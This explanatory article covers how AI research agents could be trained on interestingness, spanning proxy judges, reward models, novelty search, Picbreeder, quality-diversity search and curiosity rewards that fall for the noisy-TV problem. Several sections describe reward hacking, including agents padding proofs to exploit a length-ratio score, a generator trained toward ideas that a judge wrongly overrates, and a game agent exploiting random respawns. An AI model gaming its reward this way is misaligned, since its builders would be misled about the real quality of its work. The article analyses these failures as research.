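# Interestingness as a Training Signal for AI Research Agents

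## What does it mean to train a research agent on interestingness?

An AI research agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out steps of scientific work, such as proposing a hypothesis, writing code, running an experiment, reading the result and trying again. Most agents work on problems that people give them. An open-ended research agent picks its own questions and keeps producing new ones, with no fixed final goal, so it needs a rule for deciding which ideas to spend computing time on. Training it on interestingness means rating how interesting its ideas are, using the ratings to choose which ones to pursue, and changing the agent so that its later ideas rate higher.

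When people supply the problems, the agent doesn't have to judge which ones are worth solving. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems to start with. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. At that rate, a model can easily write more than its readers can read. As results become easier to generate, selecting among them becomes the bottleneck, according to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026). An agent without a list of problems has to decide which conjecture to try first and which of its own new conjectures to show anybody.

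Some agents already choose their own research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly went from forming its own question to revising a finished paper, with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but low on novelty and generality. Setting the research area in one or two sentences was enough to change the kind of research the agent produced. The paper concludes that such agents now need the most work on formulating questions that matter.

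### Open-endedness depends on the observer

For years, researchers loosely called a system "open-ended" if it kept producing new and interesting things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives the term an exact definition. A system is open-ended for a particular observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact can be any output, such as a design, a proof or a way of playing Go.

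Formally, the observer has seen every artifact up to time t and tries to predict the one that appears at a later time T. ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction, by whatever measure the observer uses, and E is the average over chance.

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

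A series of artifacts is novel if an observer whose knowledge is fixed would always find a later one harder to predict, and learnable if the observer can predict a given artifact better after studying for longer. Requiring both rules out random noise, which some curious agents get stuck on (the noisy-TV problem).

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that designs aircraft. The designs may be novel to a mouse, but they are not learnable because the mouse cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft could follow every design but might find none of them novel.

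The definition includes interestingness only implicitly, through the observer's choice of error measure. The features an observer wants to predict well are the ones that observer finds interesting, so whoever picks the observer decides what counts as interesting before the system runs. The definition doesn't mention truth or usefulness, and Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics or biology, an open-ended system may end up producing "obscure theorems, useless proteins".

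### Novel, surprising, interesting, useful, true

An invented example shows how these words differ. Suppose an agent has records of 30,000 beehives over ten winters, with each hive's location, autumn mite count, treatments and feed, and whether its colony survived to spring. The agent reports five candidate findings, which the table ranks from 1 (highest) to 5.

| Candidate finding | Novelty | Surprise | Interestingness | Usefulness | True? |
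|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies with many mites in autumn die more often | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Treating for mites in August saves more colonies than treating in September | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Autumn feeding kills colonies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | no |
| Hives whose registration number ends in 7 survive better | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | no |
| Losses spread eastward, from one apiary to the next, year by year | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | unknown |

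Novelty is difference from what people have seen before, by a stated measure and against a stated record, which here is the published literature on bees. The registration numbers rank first for novelty because nobody thought to look at them. Surprise is how far a result departs from what an observer expected. Beekeepers feed colonies to keep them alive, so the claim that feeding kills them is the most surprising. Interestingness is how much an idea deserves attention according to a stated judge. Here the judge is a bee biologist, who would first want to know what is travelling east. A beekeeper might put the treatment date first instead, which would change the interestingness column but not the last column.

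Usefulness here means what a beekeeper gains by acting on the finding. Truth is not ranked, because each finding is either true or false. The feeding claim is false because keepers feed colonies that are already weak, and the weak ones die. The registration number pattern is a coincidence, because with ten final digits to compare, one will always look lucky.

An agent that reported only its top finding would report a false claim if it ranked by novelty or surprise, and an untested one if it ranked by interestingness. The example is designed to give this result, but searching a dataset commonly turns up confounded comparisons and subgroups that show an effect by chance, and these tend to look novel because nobody has found them before.

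Truth and interest differ in another way in mathematics, where a machine could list true statements forever. According to Gangloff, pure mathematicians are interested in the results that belong in a minimal framework from which the rest can be rebuilt, whereas a scientist may value the same theorem for what they can compute with it.

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) folds most of these distinctions into two requirements, novelty and value, where value covers whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. That is reasonable for a survey, but for a training signal it helps to keep the parts of value separate because they take such different amounts of effort to check. A judge can rate interest from an abstract, while checking whether an idea is true may take weeks in a laboratory. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*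 (2026) illustrates the difference with 117 agent-written papers. They could look competitive to reviewers who had only the manuscript, but none reached the standard of a top venue once reviewers also examined the experimental files.

### Who supplies the signal

The scientists who will read an agent's output cannot rate every idea it has along the way, so the builder puts a stand-in for them inside the system. Hughes and colleagues call this a proxy observer, which guides the system toward things that the real observer would find novel and learnable. Several kinds of proxy observer are in use.

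Human ratings are the closest signal to what the builder wants, but also the scarcest. Human attention is already short in ordinary publishing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before, and responded by limiting how much each author may submit. The count covers all papers, whether people or AI wrote them. An agent in training may need ratings for many thousands of ideas.

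A language model can cheaply score an idea or pick the better of two. The argument for trusting its judgment is that it has picked up human notions of interest from the vast amount of human writing it learned from. Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, proposed using language models this way in a 2026 talk. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) describes the approach as her stopgap in the absence of a direct measure of novelty or interest.

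Communities also leave records of what they valued, such as citations, prizes and lists of famous theorems. Gangloff uses several, including the "main results" that contributors mark in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. These records reflect real decisions by people with no stake in the experiment. But they arrive late, and citations can take years, so builders normally train a model to predict the record and use the prediction as the score.

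The signal can also be a formula. A program can compute how far an idea is from earlier ones, how badly the agent predicted an experiment's outcome, or how long a theorem's proof is relative to its statement. Anyone can inspect a formula and run it a million times, but it may not measure anything scientists care about.

### Filtering, steering and changing the model

Wherever the score comes from, builders can lean on it lightly or heavily.

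The lightest use of an interestingness score is to filter finished ideas. The score determines which ideas a person sees, but doesn't affect what the idea generator, the model that proposes them, writes. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports 219,655 valid research ideas from 232,800 runs, and anyone who wanted to read only the best hundred would need such a filter.

A score can also steer a search while it runs. In an evolutionary search, the program keeps a population of ideas, uses the generator to write variations on them, scores the variations, keeps the best and repeats. After fifty rounds, every surviving idea is the product of fifty rounds of selection and may be very different from anything the generator would write if asked once. The search doesn't change the generator's weights, the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour, so the generator is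 the same afterwards as it was before.

The heaviest use of the score is as a training reward, which changes the agent's weights. Training makes high-scoring ideas more likely, and the change carries over to every later prompt. Optimization pressure is a loose name for how strongly ideas have been selected for their score. It usually increases from the lightest use to the heaviest, but filtering a million ideas can apply more pressure than a few light steps of training.

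Reinforcement learning is the usual way to change a model's weights using reward. The model tries something and receives a number, and an update makes the choices that led to high numbers more likely. In Go, the rules provide the number because a game ends in a win or a loss. Research has no such rule, and Air Street Press points out that deciding what counts as progress on an open question is the actual work.

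When the number is supposed to reflect human preference, builders often train a reward model to produce it. People look at pairs of ideas and say which they prefer. The reward model learns to give each idea x a score r(x) so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice, commonly by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point gap then means people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap means about 88%. After training, the reward model will score any idea, including ideas unlike those in its training pairs.

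Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, turns such scores into updates by comparing several ideas that the generator writes for the same prompt. If four ideas score 4, 5, 5 and 8, subtracting their average (5.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (1.5) gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the last idea more likely and the others less likely. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5 would produce the same update because GRPO only uses how each score compares with the rest of the group, so the best idea in a poor group still becomes more likely.

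Scoring ideas one at a time also doesn't measure how varied they are as a collection. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each count as novel against the literature and still follow only a handful of templates.

### Why a good proxy can fail under training

The ratio of proof length to statement length is a decent proxy for what mathematicians value. In Gangloff's data, it ranks a theorem that Mathlib's contributors marked as a main result above an unmarked one from the same subfield in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is plausibly because people rarely make a proof longer than it needs to be, so a long proof of a short statement tends to indicate a deep theorem. An agent rewarded for the ratio could look for deep theorems, but it could also pad its proofs, which is much easier. This weakness could not have been seen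 in Mathlib, because its contributors had nothing to gain by padding.

Gangloff did not train an agent this way, so the padding is a prediction. In the same study, a weighted combination of many features did better than the ratio alone, ranking 78% of pairs correctly. A language model then wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, such as special cases or weaker versions. Without the features that gave away the answer through the surrounding text, the combined score put the real theorem first in only 33% of groups, against 21% for a random pick. It did this poorly even though the variants were not written to fool it and merely differed from the theorems on which it had worked well.

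Even if a judge is unbiased, the idea it scores highest will on average be worse than its score. If the judge's errors vary as much as the ideas' true worth, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the top idea's lead over the average score comes from error. Choosing the top idea still helps, because the other half of the lead reflects true worth.

Errors are worse when they cluster in one kind of idea. A judge might rate ideas sensibly except for one in 5,000, which it wildly overrates, perhaps because the proposal claims to unite two distant fields. A trial on 500 ideas has only about a one in ten chance of including any of these, so the judge will probably pass. But if it then filters 219,655 ideas, about 44 of them will rank in the top hundred. A search would use them as the starting point for new ideas. Training would be worse still, because each time such an idea appeared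 in a group, it would outscore the others and become more likely, until the generator wrote mostly ideas of this kind. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The judge would still be as accurate on ordinary ideas as it was in the trial, so a builder who wants to know whether it will remain reliable during training has to test it on ideas from a generator that has already trained against it.

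## Does searching for novelty alone find anything worthwhile?

A builder who distrusts every judge of what is worthwhile could reward an agent only for doing something it hasn't done before. In some simulated tasks, this reaches a goal that rewarding progress toward the goal almost never reaches, even though it sounds like a way to produce endless junk. The best-known method of this kind is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested on simulated robots in *Abandoning Objectives*.

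### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an evolutionary search that differs from the usual kind only in which candidates count as best. In these experiments, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a robot, and each round had five steps.

1. Run every candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, the description was just the point where it stood when time ran out.
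2. Gather the behaviours to compare it with: those of the current population, and those in an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in this collection.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores.

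As a formula, the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The builder chooses k and the distance measure.

Suppose k is 2, the measure is squared straight-line distance, and four earlier robots stopped at (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (8, 3). Robot A stops at (2, 2). Its two nearest neighbours are each at a squared distance of 1, so its score, the average, is 1. Robot B stops at (6, 7). Its two nearest neighbours are at squared distances of 20 and 50, so it scores 35. If the exit is at (2, 3), behind a wall, A is one unit from it and B is nearly six. A search that rewards closeness to the exit would breed from A, while novelty search breeds from B. Novelty search also gives a repeated behaviour a lower score. Once B is in the archive, another robot that stops at (6, 7) scores only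 (0 + 20) / 2 = 10.

The exit plays no part in the score. The program checks whether a robot has reached it only to know when to stop.

### Deception and stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program with different ways of selecting robots. In the mazes, one version selected robots that finished close to the exit, another selected for novelty, and a third selected at random. In a walking task, they rewarded two-legged robots for either the distance they covered in 15 seconds or the novelty of their paths.

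| Task | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing at random.

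The hard maze has dead ends that bring a robot near the exit, while the real route first leads away from it. Researchers call a score deceptive when following it leads the search away from the goal, as rewarding closeness to the exit does here. Rewarding the walking robot for distance is also deceptive, because it favours whichever robot falls the farthest. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but topples at once scores almost nothing, even though walking needs that rhythm. More than 40% of the goal-directed runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

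The rhythmic robot that topples is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a solution without resembling it. Novelty search keeps it because it falls in a new way. After the search has used up the easy ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. The method doesn't have to try every possible network, because it looks for new behaviours and vast numbers of networks produce the same few. The program also starts with small networks and enlarges them gradually, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

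The hard maze was designed to be deceptive, so the walking task is the fairer test, and the gap there was smaller. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective. They argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for choosing a direction. If they are right, this matters most in research, where nobody knows what the steps toward a distant discovery will look like.

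### Picbreeder: people choose the pictures

Novelty search ignores whether anybody wants the results. Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's research group opened in 2007, had no overall target and let visitors choose which pictures to develop (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). A small network generated each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a shade or colour. Visitors clicked on the pictures they liked from a screen of them and got a new screen of altered copies. When satisfied, they published a picture, and anybody else could continue from it, which the site called branching.

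Visitors to Picbreeder published over 7,500 pictures in three years, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. The average published picture took 20 generations of choices in its final session and 151 when its ancestors are included, far more than one person usually has the patience for. One visitor who was varying an alien's face noticed that the eyes had moved down and the picture had begun to look like a car, and went on to breed cars. After seven years there were almost 10,000 pictures, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

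Visitors could also rate pictures. Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture, so ratings helped predict which pictures would lead to good ones. But most top-rated pictures did not come from top-rated parents. A site that let people build only on current favourites would have missed most of the later ones.

This is evidence for searching without a fixed target, but not for searching for novelty alone, because people chose the pictures they liked. There were also few of these people. One user published over 2,500 of the pictures, and the ten most prolific users published more than half of the top-rated ones.

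Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then turned six of the published pictures into targets. They kept Picbreeder's software and its method of generating pictures, but replaced the visitors' choices with a score for resemblance to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The search reproduced the simplest picture in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reproduced a warped pattern, a butterfly or a skull, although visitors had reached the skull in 74 generations with a tenth as many pictures in each. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, which a resemblance score would discard. The reproduced crescents were also more complex than the original, with about 26 connections in their networks compared with 7.

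The comparison is uneven, however, because no visitor had to produce a skull. The researchers chose the skull as a target only after one had turned up. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. Their experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a search accepting any appealing result can easily find things that are very hard to find on demand.

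Gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights directly toward a target, can also reproduce Picbreeder images well, according to earlier work cited in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026). But the resulting networks are harder to build on. The project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, compares two networks that each draw a skull. Changing single weights in the network that people bred opens the skull's mouth or winks an eye, while similar changes in the one that gradient descent produced wreck the picture.

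### Two objections

The first objection is that the builder brings knowledge of the goal into novelty search by choosing how to describe behaviour. Recording where a robot stops suits a task that consists of getting somewhere. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, two robots on opposite sides of the exit counted as the same if they were equally far from it. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39.

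The level of detail mattered much less. Novelty search solved the maze reliably both when the description distinguished only four large squares and when it recorded the robot's position 200 times along the way. The search suffers when the description doesn't distinguish a stepping stone from a dead end, so a builder needs some idea of which differences matter. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (Paolo, 2022) presents a method that learns the description from the robot's sensor data, for cases where designing it by hand is hard.

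The second objection is that almost everything in a vast space is new but worthless. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls. A robot could then earn a high novelty score by wandering across empty ground in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2 of 100, so going back to the objective did not help.

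A wide space also contains things that count as different only because of how variety is measured. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images, in place of the visitors. They measured variety by having a model describe each picture in a sentence and calculating how widely the descriptions spread. People's pictures scored 0.730 and pictures from purely random choices scored 0.692. Gemini's scored only 0.696 because it published dozens of near-copies of the same few forms. Assigning Gemini 1,000 different personalities raised its score to 0.734, just above people's, but 10–20% of those pictures were busy, mostly grey patterns that showed nothing recognisable. An agent rewarded for this kind of variety could therefore reach a human-level score partly by making visual noise.

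### Adding a standard of quality

One approach is to reward novelty only among candidates that pass a minimum test. Lehman and Stanley compare this with nature, where an organism has to reproduce but can otherwise live in almost any way. For a research agent, the minimum might be that the code runs and the result replicates on a second attempt.

Quality-diversity search goes further by making similar candidates compete on quality. In its most common form, MAP-Elites, the builder picks a few features and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The program takes a random candidate from the grid, alters it, and measures the new candidate's quality and features. The new candidate goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. A weak candidate can therefore stay in a cell until a better one reaches it, but it can't displace good candidates in other cells.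 The grid also bounds the space, much as the outer walls did in the maze, because novelty is rewarded only when it leads to a new cell.

Researchers usually measure such a grid by its QD-score, the total quality of the occupants:

QD = Σ f(c), summed over all filled cells c

where f(c) is the quality of the candidate in cell c. As *GAE* (2026), which uses such grids to search for scientific programs, points out, this total can never fall, because only a better candidate can replace an occupant.

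Quality is much harder to measure for a poem than for a walking robot. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to measure both quality and diversity. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, sorted them into five genres and five tones, and rated each from 1 to 10. After 200 rounds, the evolutionary search had a QD-score of 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for 200 unguided poems and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one starting poem.

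This gain may come more from the grid than from evolution. Asking GPT-4 for a poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone each time did about as well as an improved version of the search. GPT-4 was also grading its own poems. In other experiments, on short stories and opinion pieces, people rated the texts, and the search's advantage nearly vanished, with a human QD-score of 0.772 against 0.767 for repeatedly prompting a model with the same examples. The raters, who were co-authors and colleagues working blind, gave higher marks to the individual texts from repeated prompting (4.13 against 3.90). Their ratings also stopped tracking the model's at the very top of its scale, which the researchers suspect is a sign of reward hacking.

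The builder still has to name the features. A grid of genres and endings does not reward the search for trying a first-person story. The researchers suggest asking a language model which features people would care about, an idea they take from OMNI, which uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks. A system can also drop the grid and have a model check each candidate for novelty, as *QD-Rec* (2026) does to evolve recommendations. Its archive kept growing throughout each run, but the average distance between entries hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because the model compared each candidate only with its closest neighbours, so it kept admitting distinct entries from regions the archive already covered.

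### From robots and pictures to research ideas

The case for pursuing several lines of search at once does seem to carry over. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, report that ordinary evolutionary search tends to converge on a few similar hypotheses. When they sampled for a varied set of good hypotheses instead, they got better and more diverse candidates from the same number of tests in searches for molecules, equations and algorithms. A computer can score each candidate in these fields, so diversity only had to supplement a measure of quality, not replace it.

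A research idea has no behaviour to describe until someone tests it. The maze program recorded where a robot actually went, but a program that compares research proposals usually has only their text. Two proposals in different vocabularies may describe the same experiment, and two that differ by one word may have opposite results. *EvoGens* (2026), which evolves research ideas and measures novelty by how little their meaning overlaps, treats its novelty and diversity scores as proxies that don't establish scientific usefulness. Physics also limits what a two-legged robot can do, but text has no similar limit, so a language model can recombine topics and methods forever without learning anything about the world.

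Trials also take far longer in research. The successful runs in the hard maze took about 35,000 simulated trials on average. If each trial were an experiment that took a computer an hour, one run would take four years on a single machine. An agent with a realistic amount of computing time has to discard most of its ideas before testing them, so it needs a way to estimate their worth, and novelty doesn't provide one.

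Picbreeder users could judge a picture just by looking at it, since a picture that looked like a skull to the person choosing it had succeeded. Reading a hypothesis isn't enough to judge it, because it can look like a discovery to every reader and still be false.

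## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise, and what prevents it?

An agent that runs experiments can test ideas as well as read about them. It can predict what an experiment will show, compare the prediction with the result, and spend its time where its predictions are poor, since it presumably has most to learn there. Researchers call such an agent curious. Its reward is intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the agent's own experience rather than from success at an outside task. But predictions also stay poor wherever the results are random.

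### From prediction error to compression progress

The original form of the idea, by Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewards prediction error directly. In current notation,

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

where s is what the agent observes now, a is the action it takes, f(s, a) is its prediction of the next observation, and s′ is what it then observes. The agent trains its model f on the same observations, so familiar things become predictable and stop earning reward. A random thing never becomes predictable.

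In the same year, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded the change in how reliable the predictions are. This is learning progress:

r = e(before) − e(after)

where e is the model's error on some kind of observation before and after it learns from more data. A constant error earns nothing, however large it is.

Compression progress also counts the size of the model. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain it, the agent adds up the bits needed to write down its model M and the bits needed to write down all its data D with the model's help. The reward is the reduction in this total:

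r = [L(M) + L(D | M)](before) − [L(M) + L(D | M)](after)

Suppose an agent can watch one of three lights, each on or off at every tick of a clock. The first is always on, and the agent knows this. The second alternates between on and off, but the agent hasn't learned this yet. A fair coin flip sets the third at each tick. The agent predicts the probability that the light will be on, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for on, 0 for off). It starts by predicting 50% for the second and third lights. Assume that each visit to the second light halves the gap between the agent's prediction and the truth.

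| Visit | Error, known light | Error, alternating light | Error, coin light | Progress, known light | Progress, alternating light | Progress, coin light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Total over 100 visits | 0 | 0.333 | 25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

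When the reward is prediction error, the two unfamiliar lights give the same reward on the first visit. On the second visit, the coin light gives four times as much as the alternating light, and it keeps giving 0.25 per visit forever. When the reward is learning progress, only the alternating light gives any reward, and almost none remains by the fourth visit.

Compression progress gives the same ranking. A record of 1,000 ticks takes 1,000 bits to store if the agent knows no pattern in it. If the rule "it alternates" takes 20 bits to write down, discovering it gives a one-time saving of 980 bits. The coin light's record still takes 1,000 bits after the agent has studied it. Memorising that record would let the agent predict it perfectly, which would look like learning progress if the agent tested itself on old data, but it wouldn't count as compression progress because the memorised list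 also takes 1,000 bits.

People need not find an alternating light interesting. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Rayhawk with the general point that some things that are interesting by this definition are not interesting to people.

### A television in a maze

Prediction error is easy to compute, and it works better than the example suggests. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that a game had ended. They predicted a condensed numerical description of the screen, because predicting every pixel worked badly.

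With the best features, the curious agents scored higher than random ones in 75% of the Atari games. One agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit creates a less familiar arrangement, while losing brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learned to stay alive and scored points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suspect that this works because game designers show players new things as they progress. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

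The researchers found no agent stuck on noise in these games, so they tried to cause the problem in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the maze's goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Even a perfect model of the maze would not have removed the agent's attraction to the television, because a randomly chosen channel cannot be predicted.

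Inverse dynamics features, one of the two kinds in this test, should have helped. They come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. Leaves blowing in the wind and a television that flickers by itself don't help with this prediction, so the features tend to leave them out. But once the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is evidence that it pressed the button, so encoding the screen helps predict the action. The agent controls whether the picture changes but not which picture comes next, so filtering by control lets in noise that the agent can produce whenever it likes.

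*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested such features in MountainCar, a simple task in which an agent drives a car in a valley. The agent visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed, but only 13% when the researchers added an action that replaced the observation with random numbers.

Ordinary games can contain such traps too. In the Atari game Bank Heist, leaving a maze and coming back puts the banks in new random places. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that a curious agent went in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite as it went. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

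### Subtracting the expected noise

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if no amount of data would. Mavor-Parker and colleagues try to estimate the aleatoric part and subtract it. Their model predicts both the next observation and how far that prediction is likely to be off. Averaged over the D numbers that make up an observation, the reward is

r = (1/D) × Σ [(s′ − ŝ)² − η σ̂²]

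where ŝ is the predicted value, σ̂² is the predicted variance and η sets how much of it to subtract. For the coin light, a trained model would predict a variance of 0.25, which cancels the error of 0.25 when η is 1. During training, a high predicted variance softens the penalty for a wrong prediction but carries a penalty of its own, so the model can't excuse every error as noise.

In grid worlds of four and six rooms, a noisy television greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected the agent using the new method. The new method also performed best in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the researchers added an action that replaced the screen with unrelated photographs. Without that action, two older methods did better than the new one.

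The subtraction depends on an accurate variance estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that such estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, which are the ones a curious agent looks for. The model could also mistake a pattern it hasn't learned yet for noise. The reward would then vanish, and the agent would leave before it had enough data to correct the mistake.

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a memory of its past prediction errors and rewards only errors of an unfamiliar kind. White noise produces a new picture each time, but the agent fails to predict it in much the same way. The paper added this memory to random network distillation, an established curiosity method that rewards the agent for observations on which one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. In a maze where the agent could watch white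 noise wherever it went, the memory improved the method by about 25%. Even so, the combination earned an average of 0.9, compared with 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity, and every other curiosity method tested did worse than having none.

### Rewarding improvement

The worked example made learning progress look easy to measure because the table used the true average error. A real agent sees one outcome at a time, and one lucky prediction looks like improvement. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, deals with this by training a second network to predict the first one's typical error:

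r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′)

MSE is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation o′, and g(o, a) is the second network's estimate of the log error that the previous version of the model would have made after observation o and action a. If the world is equally unpredictable before and after an update, the two terms cancel on average. Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. Comparing the two versions of the model on a single outcome gives no such guarantee and can produce a negative reward even when the model has learned something.

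One test used images of handwritten digits, some followed by an identical image and others by a random one. The new method's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. The variance-subtracting method took about 400 steps, and gave more reward for the random images until then. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method reached an average of 1,348 across a clean version and two noisy ones, 7.6% more than the next best method. In the clean version alone, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better.

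The results in MountainCar show the trade-off more clearly. The table gives the share of 100 regions that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With a noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
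| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's performance fell the least when noise was added, but four of the six other methods in the full comparison beat it when there was no noise, so protection against noise seems to reduce performance in environments without it. The method's lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points from run to run.

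The guarantee assumes that noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, and a maze with a television in one corner violates that assumption. In the example with the lights, the error on the alternating light falls by a factor of four per visit, so a reward based on the log error would be 1.39 every time, even for improvements too small to matter, until the network could not improve further. In practice, networks do reach such a limit, as the test with digits shows.

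### Comparing several models

Another way to tell ignorance from noise is to train several models on the same data and see where their predictions differ. After enough tosses of a fair coin, the models all assign heads a 50% chance, so they agree even though none can predict the next toss. They disagree where they have too little data to learn what to predict.

Conditional Information Gain, by Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, adds a correction for repetition. Their agent plans by imagining 15 steps ahead, and a reward for disagreement alone would let it plan to visit one puzzling corridor 15 times and collect the full reward each time. The new reward for step t is

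r = log(K + N − R)

where K is the disagreement among the models at that step, N is the estimated level of noise, and R is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same plan already cover. Suppose K is 1 at each of two steps and N is 0.1. If the second step probes something unrelated to the first, R is 0 and the reward is log 1.1, or about 0.10. If it probes exactly the same thing, R is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the reward drops to about −1.66. The formula approximates the information that a whole plan would give the agent about its world. It is related to Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence shifts an observer's beliefs.

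Joseph and colleagues compared their method with six others on twelve tasks, five of which included an action that triggered noise. In the three noisy grid worlds, every method except theirs and plain disagreement dropped to almost no successes, and theirs beat plain disagreement in all three. Their method had the highest combined score across all twelve tasks, but simpler methods beat it on some. In one clean maze, an agent rewarded for visiting varied states succeeded about twice as often, and in one noisy puzzle a cruder combination of rewards won, which the researchers can't explain.

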